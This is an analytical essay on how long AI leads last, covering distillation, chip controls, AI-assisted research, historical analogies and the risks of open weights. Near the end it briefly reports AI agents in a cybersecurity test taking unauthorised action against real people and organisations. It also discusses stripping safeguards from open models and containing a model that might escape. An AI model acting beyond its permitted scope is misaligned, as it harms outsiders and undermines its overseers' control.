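The estimate of a few months agrees with the measurements, but the claim that China cannot pass the leader is harder to defend from distillation alone. After distillation, a model can train on problems whose answers a computer can check, and nothing in that process limits it to the level of the model it learned from. A shortage of chips would limit it, and Anthropic's argument does depend on one, since Anthropic says that China has limited capacity to make its own. If Chinese chip factories caught up, a reliance on distillation would not keep Chinese models from passing the leader.

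Alvin Wang Graylin replies that all laboratories distil. That answers the charge that Chinese companies are behaving unusually badly, but does not address Anthropic's explanation of why they are so close behind.

### Chips and unreleased models

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Over roughly the same period, China's lag in AI shrank from more than a year to a few months. This does not prove that export controls have failed, because Chinese companies might have caught up or taken the lead without them.

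Epoch's data suggest that a very large disadvantage in training compute set the Chinese company Moonshot back by about half a year. Epoch estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released the following January, with 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eighty-sixth as many. The two models have almost the same score, 147.4 and 148.2. However, Epoch calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, and Grok 4 was not an especially efficient model. Kimi K2.5 scored two points below GPT-5, which was released nearly six months earlier and used perhaps eleven times as much compute.

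Controls may matter more in the future than they have so far, because companies also need chips for experiments and to run automated researchers.

All the lags above count from the day the public could use a model, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026, then released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone on 9 June. Raschka counts Ergo's 177 days from the June release. If Mythos Preview was already as good as Fable 5, Ergo was about eight months behind. OpenAI has also published a measurement of an internal model that was ahead of GPT-6.2, its best public model, and that it had not released by late November.

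Followers can hide models too, although companies whose business depends on releasing weights have less reason to. Anthropic worries that a model could be "trained in secret" and given only to China's army and security services. Public benchmarks would not reveal such a model, so the published lag between the United States and China measures only the gap between their released products.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could also pull ahead in at least one area by training directly on live user feedback, which the makers of downloadable models mostly never see. This is a version of the data loop that Goldstein and Salib doubted, and the general lag between closed and open models shows no sign of it so far.

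### AI doing AI research

The main reason people give for expecting a lasting lead is that AI will speed up AI research, and several laboratories released evidence about this in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measured how its own staff use coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, and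 that OpenAI still calls humans "central to AI development".

These rates show that agents are improving quickly, but they don't measure how much agents speed up research. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and an agent that does half the tasks may leave the slowest half to the researchers.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an attempt by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to measure how much AI was speeding up model development at Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks there between August and October, studying internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier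 one depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because that evidence could "accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks its lead consists partly of knowledge a rival could gain by reading.

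The blogger nostalgebraist explains the doubling differently in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that is still growing. OpenAI's pace of progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this account, Anthropic sped up because it adopted a method OpenAI already had, about a year late, and not because AI was helping it. It then overtook OpenAI. If so, the speed-up is an example of a lead ending after a competitor adopts the leader's method.

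Data on pretraining, the first stage of making a language model, point to a more recent acceleration. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss, or prediction error, of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same private sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

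Loss alone is a poor measure of a lead. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes Anthropic's own loss curve, points out that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. Models that clearly differ in capability can also have similar losses, as GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 do even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

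In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) also offers an ordinary explanation for the sudden fall, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research and a large stock of unused chips within a few months. A backlog like that would produce one jump, whereas AI that improves its successors should produce repeated jumps, so another year of data would probably show which explanation is right.

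In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of the changes, and its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. It credited an unusually strong model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and to investment in its organisation. In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The two statements may use different definitions, or the situation may have changed in the weeks between them. The October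 account is better evidence because it rests on measurements, while the November one rests on an executive's remark.

A lead would become permanent only if each speed-up led to another. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort makes the AI better. Davidson takes METR's finding as strong evidence for the first link. It is weaker evidence for the second, because experiments also need chips. A doubling of pace without any obvious shortage of chips rules out the most pessimistic views of that link, but a shortage could still slow progress later. Davidson calls an explosion of this kind "far from inevitable".

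Even a working self-improvement loop would help the leader only while followers lacked the same tool. A laboratory in Beijing or Paris that can rent the leader's best model, or download one four months behind it, also gets much of the speed-up. For this reason, Interconnects calls claims that self-improvement will give closed laboratories an unassailable advantage "overblown". Those claims would be more plausible if the leader let only its own staff use its best research models.

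### Why a constant lag can be a widening gap

A lag in months does not say how much better the leader is. If some measure of ability doubles every *d* months and the follower is *m* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(*m*/*d*)

If a measure of AI capability doubles every year, a leader six months ahead scores 2^(6/12), or about 1.4, times as high as the follower. If it doubles every three months, the leader scores 2^(6/3), or 4, times as high. So if progress sped up from the first rate to the second, the gap in capability would widen even if the follower stayed exactly six months behind.

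| Lag | Doubles every 12 months | Doubles every 6 months | Doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| **6 months** | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| **12 months** | 2 | 4 | 16 |

AI progress seems to have sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and traced it to reasoning models. A three-month lag today may therefore mean a bigger gap in ability than a six-month lag did in 2024.

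Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) made the same calculation with real data. It used METR's estimates of how long a task, in hours of human work, a model can complete half the time. Mozilla found that open models were 4.4 months behind on this measure and that closed models were doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Claude Opus 4.6 can handle tasks of about 12 hours, while an open model of the same date can handle tasks of roughly seven.

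Mozilla also estimates that the task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This forecast is weak because both trends rest on a small number of models, and because models trained by distillation should improve more slowly as they approach the level of the models they learn from.

The choice of measure matters as much as the lag. The ability to do tasks 1.74 times as long is worth a great deal to a software company whose typical project takes ten hours, but nothing to one whose projects take two hours. On a measure that rises by a fixed amount each year, such as Epoch's index, a given lag would always produce the same gap.

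### How long a lead would have to last

In trade, a leader with an advantage of only a few months can keep charging a premium if it releases each new model before its customers' contracts run out, but it will not win the whole market that way. Most firms take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, so a country that gets each model three or six months late loses little of the benefit of using AI. To shut out competitors, the leader would have to stay ahead for several rounds of contracts, at a level of quality that most customers needed.

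Months matter much more in cybersecurity. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get equally good models without safeguards. Four to seven months is probably enough for a large cloud company, which can update its own machines, but it is not enough for a hospital with equipment that the manufacturer no longer supports. Defenders can also have much less time than the lag suggests. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Defenders in that case had only the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Uren (2026), writing in June about a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand,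 concluded that open models had already made the debate over restricting Mythos moot.

The kind of military lead that Aschenbrenner describes would usually have to last years, because a country still has to build whatever its AI designs. A rival six months behind may have the same designs before the first factory opens. AI that sped up manufacturing as much as research would shorten that time, but the evidence from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind concerns software. Drones that an army already owns are a likelier exception, because the army can improve them overnight with new code, and a few months' lead in that code might be enough to win a campaign.

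## What electricity, railways and other past technologies show

Data on how long AI companies stay ahead go back only a few years, so both sides also argue from older technologies. People who expect AI to spread cite electricity and the railways, while people who expect a single winner cite the atomic bomb or Google. Catalini relies heavily on this history to argue that most of AI's value will go to the many firms that use it. His main figures for electricity and the railways agree with the work of economic historians, but their account is less reassuring than his.

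### Electricity

Paul David drew the best-known comparison between electricity and computing. By 1990 firms had been buying computers for years, yet productivity had hardly risen. David pointed out that electricity had been just as slow to raise productivity. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an interactive summary of his paper, dates the first central power stations to 1881 and the gain in factory productivity to the 1920s, about 40 years later.

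The delay came mostly from the layout of factories, which *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, the shafts turned all day however few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. The first owners to buy electric motors often just put one in the steam engine's place. In the 1890s some gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. The biggest change was unit drive, a motor on every machine, because it let engineers arrange the machines in the order of the work.

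Devine's figures show why the motor alone achieved so little. Using electric motors to drive groups of machines typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of a product's cost, so the direct saving was less than 1 per cent of that cost. Reorganising the factory brought much larger gains. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a Columbia University professor, summarised manufacturers' reports of 20 to 30 per cent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. The manufacturers who reported to engineering societies were probably the satisfied ones, but even half that gain would have been worth many times the saving in coal. Most owners still waited, since it made little sense to scrap a steam-powered factory that worked.

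Catalini's figure for the spread of motors is right. Electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the power capacity for driving American factory machinery in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909 and about 78 per cent in 1929. Catalini also says that annual growth in output per worker jumped from 1.5 to 5.1 per cent, which matches David and Wright's comparison of 1899–1914 with 1919–29 in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999). But David and Wright credit both electrification and the end of mass immigration from Europe. Hourly wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before, which gave employers a reason to hire more carefully and keep workers longer. *The Dynamo & the Computer* attributes about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity to electric motors. Catalini remarks that factories "captured the upside", but their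 workers evidently got some of it too, since wages rose.

Electricity supply, by contrast, became concentrated among fewer producers. In the decade after 1899, manufacturers generated their own current for 60 to 70 per cent of their motor capacity. Then regional utilities built large power stations, linked them over wide areas and cut their prices, and factories switched to buying power. Local supply was a natural monopoly, so each area got a single supplier, and state governments regulated its prices. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly observes that electric motors decentralised the use of power but not its generation. Factories owed much of their gain to cheap power from regulated monopolies.

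Regulated monopolies did not reach everyone either. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity, because private utilities saw little profit in running long lines to a few customers. Most farms got it only after the federal government began lending to farmers' cooperatives in 1935. More than 600 million people, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, still have no electricity at home. A technology can therefore spread through the whole world economy without becoming a public good. The knowledge of how to build a generator is a public good, but electricity itself is not, because a utility can disconnect a household that does not pay and one customer's use leaves less for others.

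AI most resembles electricity in that firms must reorganize their work to benefit from it. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is doing roughly the same thing as a factory owner who attached an electric motor to the old drive shaft. AI can spread faster than electricity did because it reaches offices through existing computers and networks. But David thought that computers might meet more resistance than dynamos had, because an old factory eventually wears out and its owner has to choose a new design, whereas a company's files and procedures can last indefinitely.

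### Steam and railways

James Watt and Matthew Boulton controlled the improved steam engine under a patent that Parliament extended to 1800. After it expired, mining engineers in Cornwall patented few of their improvements, and from 1811 they published the performance of their pumping engines every month. By the 1840s the average engine did about three times as much work for each bushel of coal. The engineers had little to lose by sharing, because many investors owned parts of several mines and gained when all the engines improved. Chip companies have a similar reason to back open AI models.

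Railways offer better evidence on who gains, because economists have measured it. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated in 1964 that without railways the extra cost of transport would have lowered American output in 1890 by 2.7 per cent. Hornbeck and Rotemberg argue in *Growth Off the Rails* (2024) that most of the benefit came instead from cheaper transport helping factories to grow. In nineteenth-century census data, manufacturers in the average county spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of sales. A factory like that adds more value by expanding than it uses up, but problems such as a lack of credit kept many factories too small. Helping them to grow adds 5.5 per cent to Fogel's 2.7, for a total of 8.2 per cent. If fewer immigrants had come to a country without railways, the loss of productivity would have reached 27 per cent.

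Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that the yearly social return, meaning the gain to everyone, was 48 per cent of the $8 billion invested in the railways, and that the railway companies kept only 7 per cent of that gain. The companies therefore earned 3.4 per cent a year, close to the 3.5 per cent that Catalini reports. The gap between the two returns depends heavily on immigration, however. A 48 per cent return is $3.8 billion a year, nearly a third of American output at the time, so they appear to assume that fewer immigrants would have come without the railways. With a fixed population, the gain would be about $1 billion a year, or 12 per cent of the capital, and the companies would have kept roughly a quarter of it, leaving most of the benefit to everyone else.

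Catalini also cites an earlier paper by Dave Donaldson and Hornbeck, which found that farmland would have been worth 60 per cent less without the railways. Such a fall would have cost landowners about 3.2 per cent of national output a year. That is well under half the smaller total, so Hornbeck and Rotemberg conclude that land values leave out much of the benefit. Shippers gained too. An article from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, cites the economist Albert Fishlow's finding that average freight rates in 1890 were 42 per cent of their 1870 level, though prices in general had also fallen.

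Many of the investors lost their money. In December 1893, during a financial panic, the business weekly Bradstreet's reported that railways in receivership owned 24 per cent of the country's track. According to EBSCO's *Panic of 1893*, companies with about a third of the track went through bankruptcy between 1893 and 1897. The viable companies shed their debts, issued new shares and kept their trains running.

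Builders do not always lose, though. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes three British investment booms with different results. Investors in the 1830s earned more than they would have in the rest of the market. The boom of the 1840s was a disaster for ordinary shareholders but left Britain with a national network. In the 1860s, when few people would buy ordinary railway shares, financiers raised about £170 million through bonds and other devices, close to 20 per cent of a year's national output, and added 5,000 miles to a network of 10,000. Shareholders suffered again when prices crashed in 1866 and 1867. Parliament had let the companies take land by compulsory purchase, and in return tried to ensure they finished their lines and gave the public a real service.

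One of Catalini's railway stories also shows that the gains can go to only a few people. In 1877 the Pennsylvania Railroad, one of the most powerful corporations in America, fought a price war with its largest oil customer, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil, and lost. Within months Standard Oil was collecting 20 cents from the railway on every barrel, including those the railway carried for Standard Oil's rivals. Standard Oil was on its way to becoming a monopoly. The car industry also became concentrated. By Catalini's count more than 700 firms entered the American industry, and by 1941 three giants and a few independents remained.

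The AI companies of 2026 differ from the railways of 1890. If SemiAnalysis is right, the margin on running models is 70 per cent, far from the railways' return of 3.4 per cent, although competition or overbuilding could still bring it down. A crash would also leave later users with less than a railway crash did, because rails stay useful for decades and AI chips become outdated within a few years. Buildings and power connections last longer than chips, and anyone could go on using models that companies had already released, but somebody would have to pay for new models.

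### Ding's theory of national power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, uses this kind of history to explain how countries rise in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. In O'Reilly's summary of the book, the conventional account is that a country gets ahead by dominating the fastest-growing new industries and collecting monopoly profits from them. Ding argues instead that a general-purpose technology gives a country a lasting lead only when ordinary firms throughout its economy adopt it, over decades and faster than their rivals abroad.

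Japan is the clearest example. In the 1980s it led the world in semiconductors, consumer electronics and computer hardware, but it did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely through the rest of the economy. Ding attributes such differences to ordinary engineers rather than heroic inventors, and to what he calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, technical standards and links between universities and industry that produce competent engineers in large numbers.

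Ding's evidence is limited because his main cases are three industrial revolutions, and the countries in them differed in many ways besides their engineers. Japan's growth slowed sharply in the 1990s after its share and property prices collapsed, and that collapse would have hurt growth however well Japanese firms used computers. His theory still fits what Devine, David and Wright found in American factories, where the gains came from many people learning to redesign their own workplaces.

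Ding's theory explains how one state gets ahead of another, so its emphasis on wide use over being first is not in itself an argument for treating AI as a public good. A government could accept the theory, train a million engineers, put AI into its factories and clinics, and still forbid chip exports to its rivals. It might even restrict exports more, since a rival's everyday use of AI would look like the main threat. China has set targets for AI adoption, which it can pursue to get ahead of other states.

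The theory weakens the case for spending heavily to stay a few months ahead, since a country that adopts slowly would waste the lead. O'Reilly argues that one nation cannot keep such an important technology to itself for long, because "everybody has to have it". But 600 million people still lack electricity, so needing a technology does not guarantee access to it.

Those who believe in a decisive lead have a good reply to Ding's theory, which assumes that a country must train its engineers slowly. They expect AI to do the engineers' work. If it could, a country with enough chips would need much less skill infrastructure, and the decades Ding describes might shrink to a few years. Engineers would still have to fit the technology to each factory as long as AI could not do that itself.

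### Nuclear weapons, search engines and chips

The United States built the first atomic bombs in 1945, and the Soviet Union, helped by spies in the American project, tested one in August 1949. Graylin cites those four years as proof that leads do not last. Yet 81 years after the first bomb, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The main reason is that a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large and expensive plants can produce, and governments have used inspections, sanctions and sabotage to stop others from running them. Secrecy about the design matters less, since the basic physics has been in textbooks for decades.

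The United States treated the atomic bomb as a national asset, even in its dealings with allies. British scientists had worked on the wartime project to build it, but in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which largely cut off the exchange of nuclear information with other countries, including Britain. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

The nuclear monopoly did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage either. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 although it had no atomic bombs. The United States had only about 50, and its leaders were reluctant to use them again. Amodei or Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence might be able to disarm a country the size of the Soviet Union, which a few dozen bombs could not.

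In June 1946 the United States offered to share control of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every mine and plant that could supply material for a bomb. The authority would license peaceful uses, send inspectors everywhere and punish violations, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed first, and refused to give up its veto. In December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet consent and was never carried out.

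Bengio's proposal for internationally governed laboratories would run into the same problem. The leading country wants inspections before it gives anything up, and a country that is behind does not want inspectors in its laboratories while the leader keeps its advantage. A more modest bargain later succeeded. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, accepted inspections and received a right to peaceful nuclear technology, while five states kept their bombs. The treaty is closer to Amodei's coalition, which would share the benefits of AI but keep control of the strongest systems, than to anything Graylin recommends.

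Advanced chips could take the place of enriched uranium in such an agreement, since both are hard to make and come from a few places. But plans for a bomb are useless without the nuclear material, whereas a person who downloads a model can run it on rented or second-hand machines.

Search engines and social networks are harder for optimists to explain, because their markets concentrated even though software costs almost nothing to provide to one more user. A US federal court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly with nearly 90 per cent of American searches. In 2021 Google paid more than $26 billion, much of it to Apple, to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Facebook grew mainly through network effects, since people joined the site their friends already used.

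The first companies in these markets did not win them. Google displaced AltaVista and Yahoo, and Facebook overtook MySpace. Facebook later lost much of people's attention to TikTok, which chose videos based on what users watched and so did not need their friends to be on the app. In November 2025 another federal court ruled that the government had failed to prove that Facebook's owner, Meta, still held a monopoly. Google's position has lasted much longer, for more than 20 years.

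Google dominated search, but people in most countries could use it free in return for seeing advertisements. In China, where the government blocked it, the local company Baidu took most of the market. A winner-takes-all market can therefore give almost everyone access, as long as the owner profits from it and governments allow it. The network effects that helped Facebook are weaker for chatbots, but AI companies could easily pay for default placement, as Google did. If phones and office software come with one company's assistant already installed, many people will never compare it with another.

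Early chip technology was widely shared. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947 and from 1952 licensed it to other firms for an initial payment of $25,000. A 1956 settlement with the US government required AT&T to license its existing patents to American firms for free. Dozens of firms entered, but each generation of chips needed costlier machines and more knowledge that engineers could learn only on the job. About two dozen companies could make the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, and now two or three can. But the lead has moved between countries. American companies led until Japanese ones overtook them in memory chips in the 1980s, and Korean and Taiwanese companies later took the lead in manufacturing. Leads in this industry last a decade or more, and governments have spent heavily to shift them.

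Frontier models might follow the same path, because published research resembles Bell's cheap licences and the rising cost of training resembles that of chip factories. The comparison suggests that free knowledge does not guarantee many producers. It fits copying less well, because a rival can distil a model from another model's outputs but cannot reproduce a factory from its chips.

### GPS and the Human Genome Project

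The US Defense Department began developing the satellite navigation system GPS in 1973 to guide its own forces. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, and President Ronald Reagan promised that civilians could use GPS free of charge once it was ready. For years the government deliberately degraded the civilian signal to an accuracy of about 100 metres and kept the precise one for the military, while the Coast Guard broadcast corrections that restored accuracy for ships. President Bill Clinton's government stopped degrading the civilian signal in May 2000.

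The civilian GPS signal is now a global public good in almost every sense. Any number of receivers can use it at once for free, and American taxpayers fund it. The US armed forces still have their own encrypted signal and can jam the civilian one in a war zone. That power worries other states. The European Union and China built their own systems, and Russia kept a Soviet-era one running, partly to avoid depending on Washington. Tyagi's complaint about AI, that whoever provides a service can withdraw it, applies equally to GPS.

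GPS shows that a state can treat one technology as both a public good and a national asset, by opening an ordinary version to the public and reserving a better one. An AI company does something similar when it offers a weaker model to everyone and a stronger one to approved organisations. The comparison works for hosted models but not for published weights.

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, made its results public. Governments and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, spent about $3 billion sequencing human DNA in laboratories in six countries. In 1996 the laboratories agreed to post new sequences online within 24 hours. Two years later a private company, Celera, started a rival project and planned to sell access to its data.

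Celera sequenced some genes before the public project did, which gave economists something close to an experiment. Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had held under licence with genes that were public from the start, and found 20 to 30 per cent less later research and product development on the Celera genes. Celera's exclusivity ended by 2003, after two years at most, but the gap in research persisted. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that sharing is beneficial, and it suggests that even a short period of exclusion can do lasting damage to research.

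In *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, Coral proposes the Human Genome Project as a model for AI and considers nuclear weapons a counterproductive comparison. The model fits scientific data sets and safety tests well but frontier models badly. The project had a definite end, and no country's military felt less safe because another country could read the human genome. The project's entire budget over 13 years would cover about a month of Anthropic's spending on compute at the 2026 rate.

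### Testing a comparison with AI

David and Wright wrote in 1999 that lists of general-purpose technologies had grown so long that the concept might "be getting out of hand". Historical comparisons have a similar weakness, since people can pick whichever one supports their view. It is more useful to identify what made each technology spread or stay in a few hands, then check whether AI shares that feature.

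| Technology | Ease of copying | Scarce physical inputs | Military value | Main public policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Electricity** | Easy for engineers | Power stations, wires | Indirect | Price regulation, rural loans | Wide use, local monopolies |
| **Railways** | Easy for engineers | Land, iron | Moderate | Compulsory land purchase | Wide use, many bankrupt builders |
| **Nuclear weapons** | Design leaked within years | Uranium, plutonium | Very high | Secrecy, inspections | Nine states |
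| **Search, social media** | Code easy, users hard | Servers | Low | Little until antitrust cases | Wide use, few owners |
| **Advanced chips** | Very hard | Machines, factories | High | Subsidies, export controls | Wide use, two or three makers |
| **GPS** | Free to receive | Satellites | High | Signal opened to all | Public signal, state control |
| **Human genome** | Almost free | Few | Low | Immediate publication | Public good |

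Copying a technology spreads its benefits only if the copy includes what makes it useful. A copy of the human genome gives researchers everything they want from it, but a copy of Facebook's code would not include its users. Published AI model weights are close to the genome in this respect. Closed weights are not, though rivals can match much of what those models do within months.

Scarce physical inputs limited the number of suppliers much more than the number of users. For example, billions of people use chips from a handful of factories. AI needs more of these inputs than search or the genome did, because every answer takes computing time, so it could easily end up with few suppliers and many users. How well those users were served would then depend on regulation, as it did with electricity.

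Military value alone did not lead governments to keep a technology secret. The United States opened the GPS signal, despite some risk that hostile missiles would use it. It could do so because it still ran the satellites, whereas it could not have taken back a bomb it had shared. By that reasoning, a government that sees AI as a weapon can accept foreign customers for hosted models much more easily than published weights.

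In several cases, policy decided who gained. Farms got electricity because the government lent money, and the human genome sequence stayed public because its funders insisted on publication. AI policy is not yet settled, and these past cases cannot determine what it should be.

AI may also be able to help build its successors, which none of these earlier technologies could do. If this makes each lead longer than the last, predictions based on the earlier technologies will underestimate the leader's advantage.

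## Whether open access to powerful AI is too dangerous

For many governments, the main reason not to share AI is that it can be misused. People who compare AI to electricity or the railways seldom mention this risk. An AI model that can help a bank find a flaw in its software can help a thief find the same flaw. Specialists call such technology dual-use.

Just as a utility can disconnect a customer, a company that hosts a model can watch for abuse, ban users, repair safeguards that users have bypassed, and withdraw the model. A developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options, as AISI points out. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. The objection therefore applies mainly to publishing the weights of dangerous models. It is much weaker against cheap hosted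 access, so a government could accept it and still want every country to use AI.

### Evidence from late 2026

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) describes a test on a simulated company network whose design had passed a security review and included no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company might have done better.

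AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a closed model, without the safeguards that its customers normally meet. The results are therefore a poor guide to what customers could do with it, but a better guide to what people could do with an equally capable open model, whose safeguards they could remove. If open models stay four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, the gap AISI found in July, one with Astra's skill would appear around the middle of 2027.

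Attackers already use weaker models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers combined hacking software written for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. But the NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. This supports the objection to open access only in part, because closed models helped the attackers too and most victims could have protected themselves.

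Knowledge itself can be dangerous. On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). A published mathematical result is about as pure a public good as AI can produce, but the companies chose to keep this one excludable by withholding their methods.

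The companies published the warning but not the methods, and urged everyone to move to newer standards that do not share the weaknesses. Defenders can switch standards without knowing how the attacks work, so withholding the methods does them fairly little harm. But secrecy probably won't protect anyone for long, since the companies themselves noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

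### The sum, the best shot and the weakest link

How dangerous it is to share a technology depends partly on how many people have to be careful with it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that individual efforts can combine into a public good in different ways. If *x₁* to *xₙ* are the efforts of *n* people, the amount of the good, *X*, can be

- the sum of all their efforts: *X* = *x₁* + *x₂* + … + *xₙ*
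- the single best effort: *X* = max(*x₁*, …, *xₙ*)
- the weakest effort: *X* = min(*x₁*, …, *xₙ*)

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city's defences to illustrate three ways that individual efforts can combine. If a wall's strength depends on the total work that goes into it, every builder contributes. If the enemy will climb over the wall at its lowest point, only the height there matters. If the city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

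AI involves three kinds of public good. Shared standards for testing models are close to a sum, because each contribution improves them. A medical discovery is a best shot, because one laboratory's success is enough for everyone. Keeping a dangerous model contained depends on the weakest link, because one careless developer can let it out even if all the others are careful.

Suppose each developer has a 10 per cent chance of making a certain discovery and a 10 per cent chance of letting a dangerous model escape, and that these chances are independent.

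| Developers | Chance that somebody makes the discovery | Chance that nobody lets a model escape |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10% | 90% |
| **5** | 41% | 59% |
| **10** | 65% | 35% |
| **20** | 88% | 12% |

Each new developer makes a dangerous discovery more likely and its containment less likely. Even a specialist institution can fail at containment. During a routine cybersecurity test at AISI in 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's closed model Mythos 5 had done so.

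Containment is even harder when precautions cost some developers more than others. Suppose a disaster would cost each of ten developers 100. Basic precautions cut the risk from 50 to 20 per cent, and thorough ones cut it to 10 per cent, but only if all ten developers take them. Basic precautions are worth 30 to each developer, and going on to thorough ones is worth another 10. Each step costs nine of the developers 5, but it costs the tenth 15 because that developer is short of staff and in a hurry. The tenth therefore takes the basic precautions and skips the thorough ones. The other nine then have no reason to go further, because their extra care would achieve nothing, and the risk stays at 20 per cent. Going on to thorough precautions would have been worth 100 to the group and cost only 60. The full loss would be larger, because the example leaves out people who do not develop AI but would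 suffer in a disaster.

If each step cost each of the ten developers 5, they could all take both steps. This agrees with Varian's result that identical contributors can reach the ideal level of care under the weakest-link rule without outside help. They still have to trust one another, as in a Stag Hunt with more than two players, because nobody gains by being careful alone.

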